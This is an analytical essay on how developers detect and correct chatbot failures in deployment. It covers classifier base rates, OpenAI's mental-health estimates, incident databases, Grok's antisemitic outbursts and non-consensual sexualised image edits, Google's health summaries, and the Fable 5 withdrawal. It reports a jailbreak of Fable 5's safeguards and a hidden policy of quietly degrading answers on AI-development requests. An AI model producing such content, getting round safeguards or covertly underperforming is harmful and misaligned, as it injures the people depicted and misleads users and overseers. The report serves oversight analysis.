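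When very few conversations are harmful (p is small), even a low rate of wrongly flagging harmless ones (f) produces far more false flags than correct ones. Catching every harmful conversation would raise the share of correct flags only from 0.94 to 0.99 per cent.

If the service handles 100 million conversations a day, the classifier flags about a million of them. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each can check 160 in an eight-hour day, so the company needs about 6,300 reviewers on duty every day. Each of them finds one or two harmful conversations per shift. Staying alert is difficult because a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 99 per cent of the time. The classifier misses another 500 harmful conversations a day.

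A second, slower classifier can make the work manageable. Suppose it re-examines only the flagged conversations, keeps 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly keeps 2 per cent of the others. About 285 flags per million conversations remain, of which 30 per cent are right, and 180 reviewers can handle them. However, the two classifiers together miss 14 or 15 of every hundred harmful conversations, while the first alone misses five. The second classifier will also remove fewer false flags if it makes the same mistakes as the first, such as flagging crime fiction.

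The numbers in this example are invented, but OpenAI describes the same trade-off in its October 2025 post and compares it to screening for a rare disease. The company has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. Sidhu and colleagues list balancing sensitivity against "alert fatigue" as an unsolved problem in monitoring.

Base rates also make it hard to measure how common a problem is. The classifier above flags about 1.01 per cent of conversations, a hundred times the true rate of harm. The developer can correct for false flags if it knows how often they occur:

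estimated rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

With the right value of f, 1 per cent, this gives the correct result, 0.01 per cent. If the developer believes that f is 0.95 per cent, an error of only 0.05 percentage points, it gives 0.063 per cent, about six times the correct result.

### Small shares of a very large number

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often signs of distress appeared in ChatGPT's live traffic. To make them, it wrote detailed guides to these signs and had outside clinicians review its definitions. Platformer converted the estimated shares into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

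| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the figures in the last column can't be added together. The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI called the estimates an initial analysis and warned that they might change significantly as its methods improved. It gave no error rates for the detection, so outsiders can't tell how much false positives affect the results.

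OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and describes new tests that simulate long conversations, but it gives no new figures for the share of users who show signs of mental health problems. If the earlier shares still held for today's 1.2 billion users, about 840,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.8 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

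None of this establishes that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Mental illness is common, and people in distress may turn to a chatbot because it is available at night and doesn't judge them. The estimates describe ChatGPT's users, not the quality of its answers. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update had led to 65 per cent fewer answers that fell short of its standards in conversations about psychosis, mania and suicide, and about 80 per cent fewer where users seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, automated graders judged 92 per cent of the new model's answers acceptable, up from 27 per cent for the previous GPT-5 model.

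OpenAI built these tests from cases that its earlier models had handled badly, so the remaining 8 per cent does not measure the failure rate in ordinary use. The true rate could be much lower and still matter. Of 2.5 billion messages a day, the 0.05 per cent with some sign of suicidal thoughts come to 1.25 million. If ChatGPT answered one in a hundred of those badly, it would give 12,500 bad answers a day.

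Companies can notice a faulty update because complaints jump on a particular date. Emotional reliance is harder to notice because it builds up over months, in conversations where each answer may be kind and reasonable. The share of users who are emotionally reliant in a given week can stay level while some recover and others become reliant, so an alarm set to detect sudden changes would not go off. OpenAI acknowledges that some risks appear only over a long conversation or across several. It added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in October 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch.

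### What monitoring cannot reach

A developer could notice more faults if it stored and read more conversations, but people tell chatbots things they would tell few others. Sidhu and colleagues point out that investigators need detailed records to trace an incident, while protecting privacy means keeping as little as possible. Removing names only partly protects users, since attackers can sometimes work out who wrote an anonymized text. When OpenAI first described its review of threats to other people, it said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because the conversations were private. Users who expect a visit from the police may also stop confiding in the chatbot, and then neither the model nor the reviewers can help them.

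Another gap arises because some business customers have contracts under which the developer doesn't keep their messages after processing them. A fast classifier can still check each message during processing, but the developer can't run slower checks, take random samples or investigate later. The customer may keep its own records, but these cover only its own users, so a fault that gives ten customers two strange answers each could seem like chance to all of them.

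Much of the harm also happens after the user has closed the app. The developer can see the chatbot's advice about a medicine, but not that the user then missed doses or that a friend has stopped calling. Even when there are warnings, they may be spread among several companies, so that each sees only some of them. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had also lost an account on the gaming platform Roblox and, according to CityNews, had posted about violence on a website devoted to gore.

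### Incident databases and what their totals mean

Public databases collect reports about many companies' products. The AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds cases in news reports. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, two independent collections, also accept submissions from the public. The AI Incident Database encourages contributors by ranking them on a leaderboard.

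Counts of reported failures are a poor measure of how often AI fails. A count can double because there were twice as many failures, or because more journalists were writing about AI. A chatbot's failures may not be counted at all if it misleads people in a language that few reporters work in.

The databases also define an incident differently, as Sidhu and colleagues show. The OECD requires actual harm, such as injury or a violation of rights, while the AI Incident Database also accepts alleged harm and near misses. The AI Incident Database could therefore record the Reddit user's claim that the flattering GPT-4o had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine, but the claim would meet the OECD's definition only if harm had followed. One category of "serious incident" in the European Union's AI Act is stricter, requiring serious harm to health.

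Repeated failures are even harder to count. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a recurring fault is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes to many people. The whole GPT-4o episode could reasonably be a single entry, and so could one false answer to an airline customer. Trends within a category are also unreliable, because the AI Incident Database hosts several classification systems but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection.

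A database entry often can't explain why a failure happened. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that investigators need activity logs, technical documentation and details of the tools an AI agent used. Voluntary public databases rarely include such sensitive material. One of their examples is the GPT-4o update, where the cause of the failure was not obvious even to OpenAI.

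Better reporting forms would help somewhat. Sidhu and colleagues propose an initial report that asks only for what people can reasonably know, followed by later reports that add the rest, with each answer marked as known, estimated or unknown. They also found that the European Commission's template asks for an incident's end date without defining "end date". One company could give the day it repaired the system and another the day the harm stopped, so comparing their correction times would be of little use.

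Aviation and medicine collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, but AI has no widely used system for doing this. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what mattered most for AI security, and sharing threats and incidents came second. Companies still have a reason to keep quiet about near misses, because one that nobody outside has noticed does not hurt their reputation.

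### Who noticed first

In the best-known cases of a chatbot misbehaving, users found the fault. They drew attention to insults from Microsoft's Tay, and in May 2025 they saw Grok bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users also publicly reported problems with GPT-4o, though some of OpenAI's testers had already had doubts about it.

OpenAI noticed the problem in the Tumbler Ridge case eight months before the public, which learned of the company's flag only after the shooting. OpenAI was also the first to report that its October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna made more factual errors, because it had measured them. It is harder to tell who first noticed the signs of distress among users. OpenAI already tracked suicide and self-harm when it produced its estimates, but it was also facing a wrongful-death lawsuit, which Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits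 for teens asking about firearms* mentions as background to the company's later safeguards.

In this small group of cases, OpenAI was good at noticing what it had set out to measure, including signs of violence in what users wrote. Outsiders were better at noticing unexpected behaviour by the model. This fits the way developers build their classifiers, but the sample is biased. If a company finds and repairs a fault quickly, the case may never become public, so companies probably notice faults first more often than the public record suggests.

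Regular figures from the companies could correct that impression. OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that it gave no baseline for comparison. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that OpenAI gave no numbers for banned accounts and did not break down the referrals by outcome. A later rise in referrals could therefore mean better detection, a lower threshold for calling the police, or more users. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and to update it every six months.

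## Correcting a chatbot while it stays online

Once a company confirms a fault, it can often limit the damage without taking the chatbot offline. It can edit the system prompt, remove faulty code around the model, restrict a feature, suppress answers to particular questions, or add a classifier. Because these fixes don't change the model's weights, the fault can reappear when someone words a request differently or uses another app that runs the same model.

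Three failures of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, involved most of these fixes. Besides its own app and website, Grok has an account on X, Musk's social network, where any user can tag it in a post and everyone can read the reply. Outsiders could therefore watch the failures and repairs as they happened.

### Editing the system prompt

According to the xAI statement in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), someone changed the system prompt of Grok's X account without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The account then brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to all sorts of questions. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that one user asked about a picture of a dog and got a long answer about killings of white farmers. xAI restored the previous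 prompt, and the problem was gone after a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

Editing the system prompt is the fastest repair, and OpenAI also began with this when it corrected GPT-4o's flattery. But an edited prompt only discourages a behaviour, and the model can still produce it.

The prompt also applies to every conversation, so an instruction about one subject can affect others. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, which it attributed to "mainstream" sources. The Decoder suspects that the altered prompt had led Grok to question mainstream accounts in general. That is plausible, but xAI had not confirmed it, and the explanation is less likely if the company had restored the old prompt the day before.

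xAI responded with several promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on each change. It would add checks to prevent employees from changing a prompt without review. And it would set up a team, on duty around the clock, to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. xAI already had a review process for prompts, but whoever made the change had got round it. This was also the second such incident in three months. In February xAI had blamed an employee who came from OpenAI for an instruction that kept Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation.

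Publishing the prompts was a real concession at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that in July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed nothing about their leading systems' prompts. Meta and DeepSeek published their models' weights but not the prompts of the chatbots they hosted.

However, a published prompt is weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves. The Decoder notes that in tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The company may have trained the model further or adjusted how it selects words. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about these controls too.

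A better check is to ask the same questions before and after the edit. Each question needs many repetitions, because a chatbot's answers vary and one sensible reply is weak evidence that the fault is repaired. By the formula for clean trials given earlier, even 20 good answers in a row are compatible with a failure rate of 14 per cent.

### Removing faulty code

Grok's next failure started at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, when a software update began adding outdated instructions to the text that the model receives. A chatbot's code assembles this text from pieces such as the system prompt, the user's message and, on X, the surrounding posts. Grok's X account went on to praise Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler". The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI stopped the account's replies, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*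 (2025).

The page *Groks instructies* reproduces xAI's full explanation, which lists 11 lines added to Grok's instructions. To find the harmful ones, engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and repeating the test. Removing each line in turn takes 11 runs, and removing every possible pair takes another 55. Pairs can matter because, as with the GPT-4o update, changes that look harmless separately may do damage together. xAI eventually blamed three lines. They encouraged Grok not to fear offending "politically correct" people, to reply like a human and keep things engaging, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which meant joining in when a thread was full of hate speech.

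xAI deleted the instructions and then simulated the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies, to confirm that they no longer did so. This is a sound way to test a repair, although it covers only failures that the company already has on record. The repair itself had few side effects. Removing outdated code can break other functions that depend on it, but xAI reported no such trouble, and its other services kept running while the X account was silent. The account was answering again within days.

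Finding the problem and deciding what to do took longer. xAI said that it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, and it disabled the account at 3:13 that afternoon. By that account, at least three hours passed before staff stopped the replies. Two months earlier, xAI had promised a team that would watch for this kind of incident day and night.

The other promises from May did not help much either. xAI had said that employees would no longer be able to change a prompt without review, but this time a code update changed the text as a side effect. xAI says it tests the complete system before releasing changes to Grok's account, but it did not explain whether this update skipped those tests or passed them despite the fault. The promise to publish prompts failed more clearly. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison reported that he could not find the line about political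 correctness in the prompts xAI had published. xAI updated the public collection by hand, and Willison recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Automatic updates would still miss text that other code adds later, unless xAI published everything the model receives apart from users' own messages.

xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". Musk gave a different impression on 12 July, when he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt. In the post, which Maginative (2025) reproduces, he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning in the large model underneath the chatbot. He expected the next version of that model to be much better.

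Both accounts can be partly right. The update explains why the outburst started when it did. But an instruction to be engaging contains nothing about Hitler, and a model's training influences how it responds to such an instruction. Deleting the lines removed the trigger but didn't change the training. xAI could have separated the two causes by giving the same lines and posts to several other companies' models. If those models had stayed civil, Grok's training would be largely to blame. xAI did not report such a comparison in its explanation.

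That same month, xAI openly used a prompt as a stopgap. Its new model, Grok 4, often searched for Musk's posts when people asked its opinion on subjects such as abortion or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, although the published prompt did not require this. Within days, xAI added a comment to the prompt that called the behaviour wrong for a truth-seeking AI and said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". The company gave no date for that fix. By 15 July it had also instructed Grok 4 to base its responses on its own analysis instead of the beliefs of Musk or xAI, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

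### Restricting a feature or its users

A company can also limit what people can do with a chatbot without changing its prompt. In February 2023 Microsoft restricted conversations with Bing Chat, its new search chatbot, to five questions each, after the chatbot had made threats and declared its love to users in long conversations. The limit also cut off people with long but harmless tasks, and Microsoft began to relax it within days. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people because it had drawn German soldiers of the Second World War, among others, as ethnically diverse. Gemini continued to answer in text, and Google began restoring the feature about six months later.

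New features, like Tay and Galactica, are easy to withdraw. Stan (2026) reports in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* that in the summer of 2026 Google withdrew an AI feature from Google Earth after a day, and Meta withdrew a photo tool from Instagram after a week.

xAI did not switch off the feature that caused Grok's third failure, at least not at first. In late December 2025, users of X began to ask Grok's account in large numbers to edit photographs of women and children so that they appeared in bikinis or without clothes. Grok posted the results publicly, often under the photographed person's own post.

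The first large study of these images came from AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined a non-exhaustive sample of 20,000 images that the account had generated between 25 December and 1 January, collected without selecting for any subject. Google's Gemini classified the images, and a person checked 100 by hand. Someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, appeared in 53 per cent of them, and 81 per cent of those people were women. About 2 per cent of the images showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud looked through this group by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire. Software estimates of age from a picture are unreliable near 18, but some of the children appeared to be under five.

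*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) later put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more, based on separate analyses by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The Center judged 65 per cent of its sample of 20,000 images to be sexualised, which would mean about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok had made, according to The Decoder. The sample included 101 sexualised images of likely children, from which the Center extrapolated a total of about 23,000. Because there were so few cases, sampling error alone gives a plausible range of 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in the partly automated classification.

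X first responded on 3 January by warning that it would suspend users who made illegal content. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that X announced no change to Grok. On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that verified users, whom it treats as subscribers, had made 22 per cent of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If subscribers kept making images at the same rate, the limit would have reduced the number of images by 78 per cent without making a subscriber's request any less likely to succeed. It also stopped non-subscribers from using the account for harmless image editing.

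On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing, this time for subscribers as well. It also blocked the generation of such images inside X in countries where they are illegal, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). The country block depends on where the user appears to be, so it does not protect a woman in Britain from a user in a country that permits such images. People can also disguise their location with widely available software. The general block on editing also prevents people from editing swimwear photos of themselves.

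xAI therefore took about two weeks to block requests that had been visible to everyone from the start. In July it had acted within hours of noticing a fault. The engineering probably doesn't explain the difference, because X was able to limit the feature to subscribers before it stopped the feature from undressing people. The company had evidently treated the images as a problem with users before it treated them as a problem with Grok.

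AI Forensics repeated its measurement on 13 and 14 January and found that the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 per cent. It concluded that X had installed some safeguards. This is good evidence that such images had become much less common in public, but it doesn't show which measure had worked. Most of the second sample probably predates X's announcement, so the fall may be due to xAI's earlier safeguards, the limit to subscribers, or users becoming wary under public scrutiny. The percentages also don't show how many images Grok was still making.

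Outside the X account, much less had changed. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found mostly nudity and sexual acts, some involving politicians or people who might be minors. The website and app could produce images far more explicit than those from the X account, and on 20 January users could still use them to make sexualised images of people.

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test of the chatbot by Reuters. Nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked Grok to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and told it that the subjects had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had described the person as particularly vulnerable,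 and in 17 they had said they wanted the pictures to degrade the person. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced such images for 29 of 43 requests.

The success rate fell from 82 to 67 per cent, but with so few requests a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten if xAI had changed nothing. It is also unclear how many of the 24 failures were due to safeguards, because Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven cases. In the rest it gave no answer, returned a generic error message, or made pictures of different people. xAI did not explain what it had changed between the two rounds, and replied to the reporters with "Legacy Media Lies".

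Reuters gave the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, which all declined every time. This indicates that a chatbot can refuse such requests reliably and that xAI's problem had a known solution. But the reporters tested plain requests, so their results don't show how the rival chatbots would respond to someone who disguised the purpose.

A reporter at The Verge also found that Grok removed clothing from photographs of him for free in the app, on the website and through the chatbot inside X. The website didn't even require an account. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* suggests that the safeguards may have covered only women. The reporter's test shows that X's limits didn't cover every way of using the same model, but photographs of one man can't establish that the safeguards depended on sex.

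Restricting a chatbot stops new images, but someone still has to find and delete the earlier ones, and copies may already have spread to other sites. Bouchaud noted on 2 January that most of the content was still available on X. In July, by comparison, xAI said within hours of disabling the account that it was removing the antisemitic posts.

The British media regulator Ofcom (2026) kept its investigation open after X announced the block. The broadcaster CNA reported that by 14 October 2026 the company, by then called SpaceXAI, had also prevented people in the UK from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content on the standalone chatbot.

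### Suppressing answers to particular questions

Google made a much narrower correction to AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes at the top of its search results, by removing multiple summaries about health. The Guardian investigated such summaries in January 2026. For the question "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", the summary listed many numbers but ignored the patient's age, sex, ethnicity and nationality. Specialists worried that people with serious liver disease might think their results were normal and skip a follow-up appointment, according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*.

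Within ten days, Google removed the summaries for that question and for a similar one about liver function tests. Two days after the Guardian reported the removal, Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) confirmed that both searches showed excerpts from ordinary web pages instead. The removal caused little disruption because people could still read those pages, though some may have lost a useful summary.

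This kind of correction is easy to get round, even by accident. When the Guardian searched for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", using the abbreviation for liver function test, it still got summaries. Google said it was reviewing those examples. iAfrica's *Google Pulls Some AI Overviews After Report Flags Misleading Health Information* reports that the reworded searches had also stopped producing summaries several hours after the Guardian's article appeared. It also reports that Google still offered to answer them in AI Mode, its separate search chatbot.

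A simple model shows why blocking individual wordings works poorly. Suppose people ask the same question in 1,000 different ways, and the second most common wording is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. The share of searches covered by the k most common wordings is then:

share = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1000)

Blocking the two most common wordings covers 20 per cent of searches, and blocking the 100 most common covers 69 per cent. The remaining 900 wordings are individually rare, so neither Google nor a journalist is likely to try them all. To cover them, Google would have to recognise the subject of a search instead of its words, and suppress every summary on that subject, including the good ones.

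Outsiders can test this correction unusually easily, because anyone can check whether a particular search still produces a summary. But nobody outside Google can see a list of the suppressed questions, and the company does not comment on individual removals. Google also disputed that much needed correcting. Its clinicians reviewed the Guardian's examples and concluded that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites.

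That defence doesn't address the whole complaint, because a correct range for healthy adults can still mislead a particular patient. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, welcomed the removal but objected that Google was "nit-picking a single search result" instead of dealing with AI health summaries as a whole. Google said it left summaries about cancer and mental health in place because they linked to well-known and reputable sources, but a summary may not agree with the source it links to. According to *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* (Mathur, 2026), the Guardian had found a summary that advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food, the opposite of what doctors often recommend.

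### Adding a classifier

A classifier can recognise a subject across many wordings, so it covers more than a list of blocked questions does. On the evening of 8 July 2025, a few hours after disabling Grok's account, xAI said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025). xAI did not describe the method, but its statement would be consistent with using a classifier to filter posts.

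Classifiers' main side effect is blocking harmless requests. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 100 of every million requests are harmful. At a lenient setting, a classifier blocks 90 of them, along with 0.1 per cent of the harmless requests, or about 1,000. At a strict setting, it blocks 99 harmful requests and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. The strict setting therefore blocks nine more harmful requests and about 9,000 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 for each additional harmful request. That may be justified if the harmful requests concern nerve gas, but hardly if they concern rude jokes.

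To check a classifier, a developer needs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones that resemble them, such as questions from a toxicology student. A high score on the harmful set alone means little, because a classifier that blocked everything would score perfectly. The developer also has to keep adding new examples, because some users will reword their requests until the classifier allows them.

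Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released to the public on 9 June 2026, came with several restrictions of this kind. When its safeguards detected certain requests about cybersecurity or biology, they passed the conversation to a less powerful model and notified the user. A false alarm therefore does less harm, because a student with a harmless question still gets an answer. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, still found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

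Anthropic took a different approach to requests for help with advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers worse without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, which described the intervention as "not visible to the user". It estimated that the intervention would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

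One argument for keeping such a limit hidden is that people who want to evade it can reword a request until the visible refusals stop, whereas a quietly weakened answer gives them no such signal. Anthropic defended enforcing the restriction through its safeguards by saying that this avoided helping those most willing to break its terms.

But secrecy also does more harm to people whom the classifier flags by mistake. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another model, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it or conclude that the idea doesn't work. Hidden limits also distort outside tests of the model, because testers would unknowingly measure a weakened version. Testers could compare the model's work on AI development with its work on equally hard problems in other fields, but a poor result might just mean that the model was worse at AI development. In practice, the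 public learned of the limit because Anthropic had written it down.

Within hours of the release, researchers and developers objected on social media. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice "appalling". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic would keep using its best model for advanced AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Some of the critics were AI safety experts who usually side with the company.

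By the following day Anthropic had decided to make the limit visible. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Anthropic did not say it would lift the restriction, so people working on advanced AI could still get less help than Fable 5 was able to give, but they would know when this was happening.

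## Withdrawing a whole model

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic took it offline for every customer. The US government had ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic could not quickly identify them. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first government intervention to lead to the suspension of general access to a model. Fable 5 stayed offline for 19 days.

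### What a withdrawal needs

To withdraw a model, the developer has to close every route to it. People could reach Fable 5 through Anthropic's own app, programming tools and API, and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On the day of release, AWS (2026) described two routes through Amazon's cloud alone. Anthropic operated one of them and could close it directly. The other, Amazon Bedrock, keeps customers' data within Amazon's infrastructure, so Anthropic had to ask Amazon to close it. The programming platform GitHub also offered Fable 5 in ten places, from its website to its phone app.

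Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. By 9:26 p.m., Amazon had posted a notice saying that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to the copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). GitHub suspended the model the same day. The notices don't show when the last request got through, but cutting off access evidently took hours.

People who rely on the model also need something to use in its place. Anthropic left its other models running, including Claude Opus 4.8, and GitHub (2026) told its customers that these were unaffected. Switching can still take some work. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised businesses to look for software that might still call the suspended model under another name, and to check whether promises to their own customers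 or the rules of their industry required a review before they moved work to another model. Some businesses may not have known that they were using Fable 5, because their software automatically adopted the latest version.

A developer whose contracts promise uninterrupted access may also have to pay for breaking that promise. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion, an American start-up, claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. But Legion sued the government, not Anthropic, so its case was mainly about the order and did not test whether a developer may interrupt service on its own initiative.

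Finally, someone must have the authority to order the withdrawal and some idea of what would justify it. The US government had that authority, but it and Anthropic disagreed about the justification.

### From a phone call to an order

Anthropic had released two versions of one model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

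Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another matter. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the most advanced models, including other companies'.

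The next day the administration demanded that Anthropic either fix the jailbreak or remove the models. Accounts differ on how much warning the company had. Officials told the Wall Street Journal they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company got a 90-minute deadline, with no earlier sign that the government saw a national security threat. The 90 minutes may refer only to the final ultimatum, but that would not fully reconcile the two accounts.

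That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that in the letter, which Bloomberg obtained, he threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

### Why a rule about foreigners cut off Americans

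The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". Blocking all foreign countries would not have been enough, because an internet address shows roughly where a device is but not its user's citizenship. A business account in Ohio may also belong to an American company whose engineers are Indian, or whose software passes on questions from customers in Spain.

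Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because the rule took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Even with a good check, it would have risked breaking the rule. Suppose a service has 10 million users in the United States and 5 per cent of them are foreign nationals under the rule. A check that recognised 99 per cent of these 500,000 people would still let 5,000 through, and each could count as a violation. The other 9.5 million users would have to prove their status before they could ask anything.

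Customers are much easier to screen when there are few of them. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, four days before it lifted the restrictions on both models. A model used by the general public can't easily be restored in stages like this.

The order's legality is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that chatbot users receive answers but never see the model's weights or code, and that the Commerce Department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on huge numbers of Fable 5's answers, a method called distillation, and so obtain part of the technology without seeing the weights. Legion's suit might have tested this argument, but the company dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer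 Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### Whether the jailbreak justified the order

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, publicly made the government's case the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he argued that only the safeguards separated the public model from the hacking abilities of Mythos, so any way around them was almost by definition serious. He added that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted "reluctantly". Sacks presented this as his belief after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is partly second-hand.

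Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. Amazon's method had led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the exploit code, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic's account is right, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep these vulnerabilities and the exploit code from attackers, since the other models stayed online.

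This reply is strong on the examples in Amazon's report but weaker on the method. A method that produces only minor results can still be a way past a model's safeguards. To learn how much the method could unlock, testers would have to apply it to tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't, and count how often Fable 5 helped. Anthropic said the method had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it gave no results from such a trial. Its account also changed somewhat. On 12 June it mentioned only the identification of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It first mentioned code for exploiting one of them in its 30 June post.

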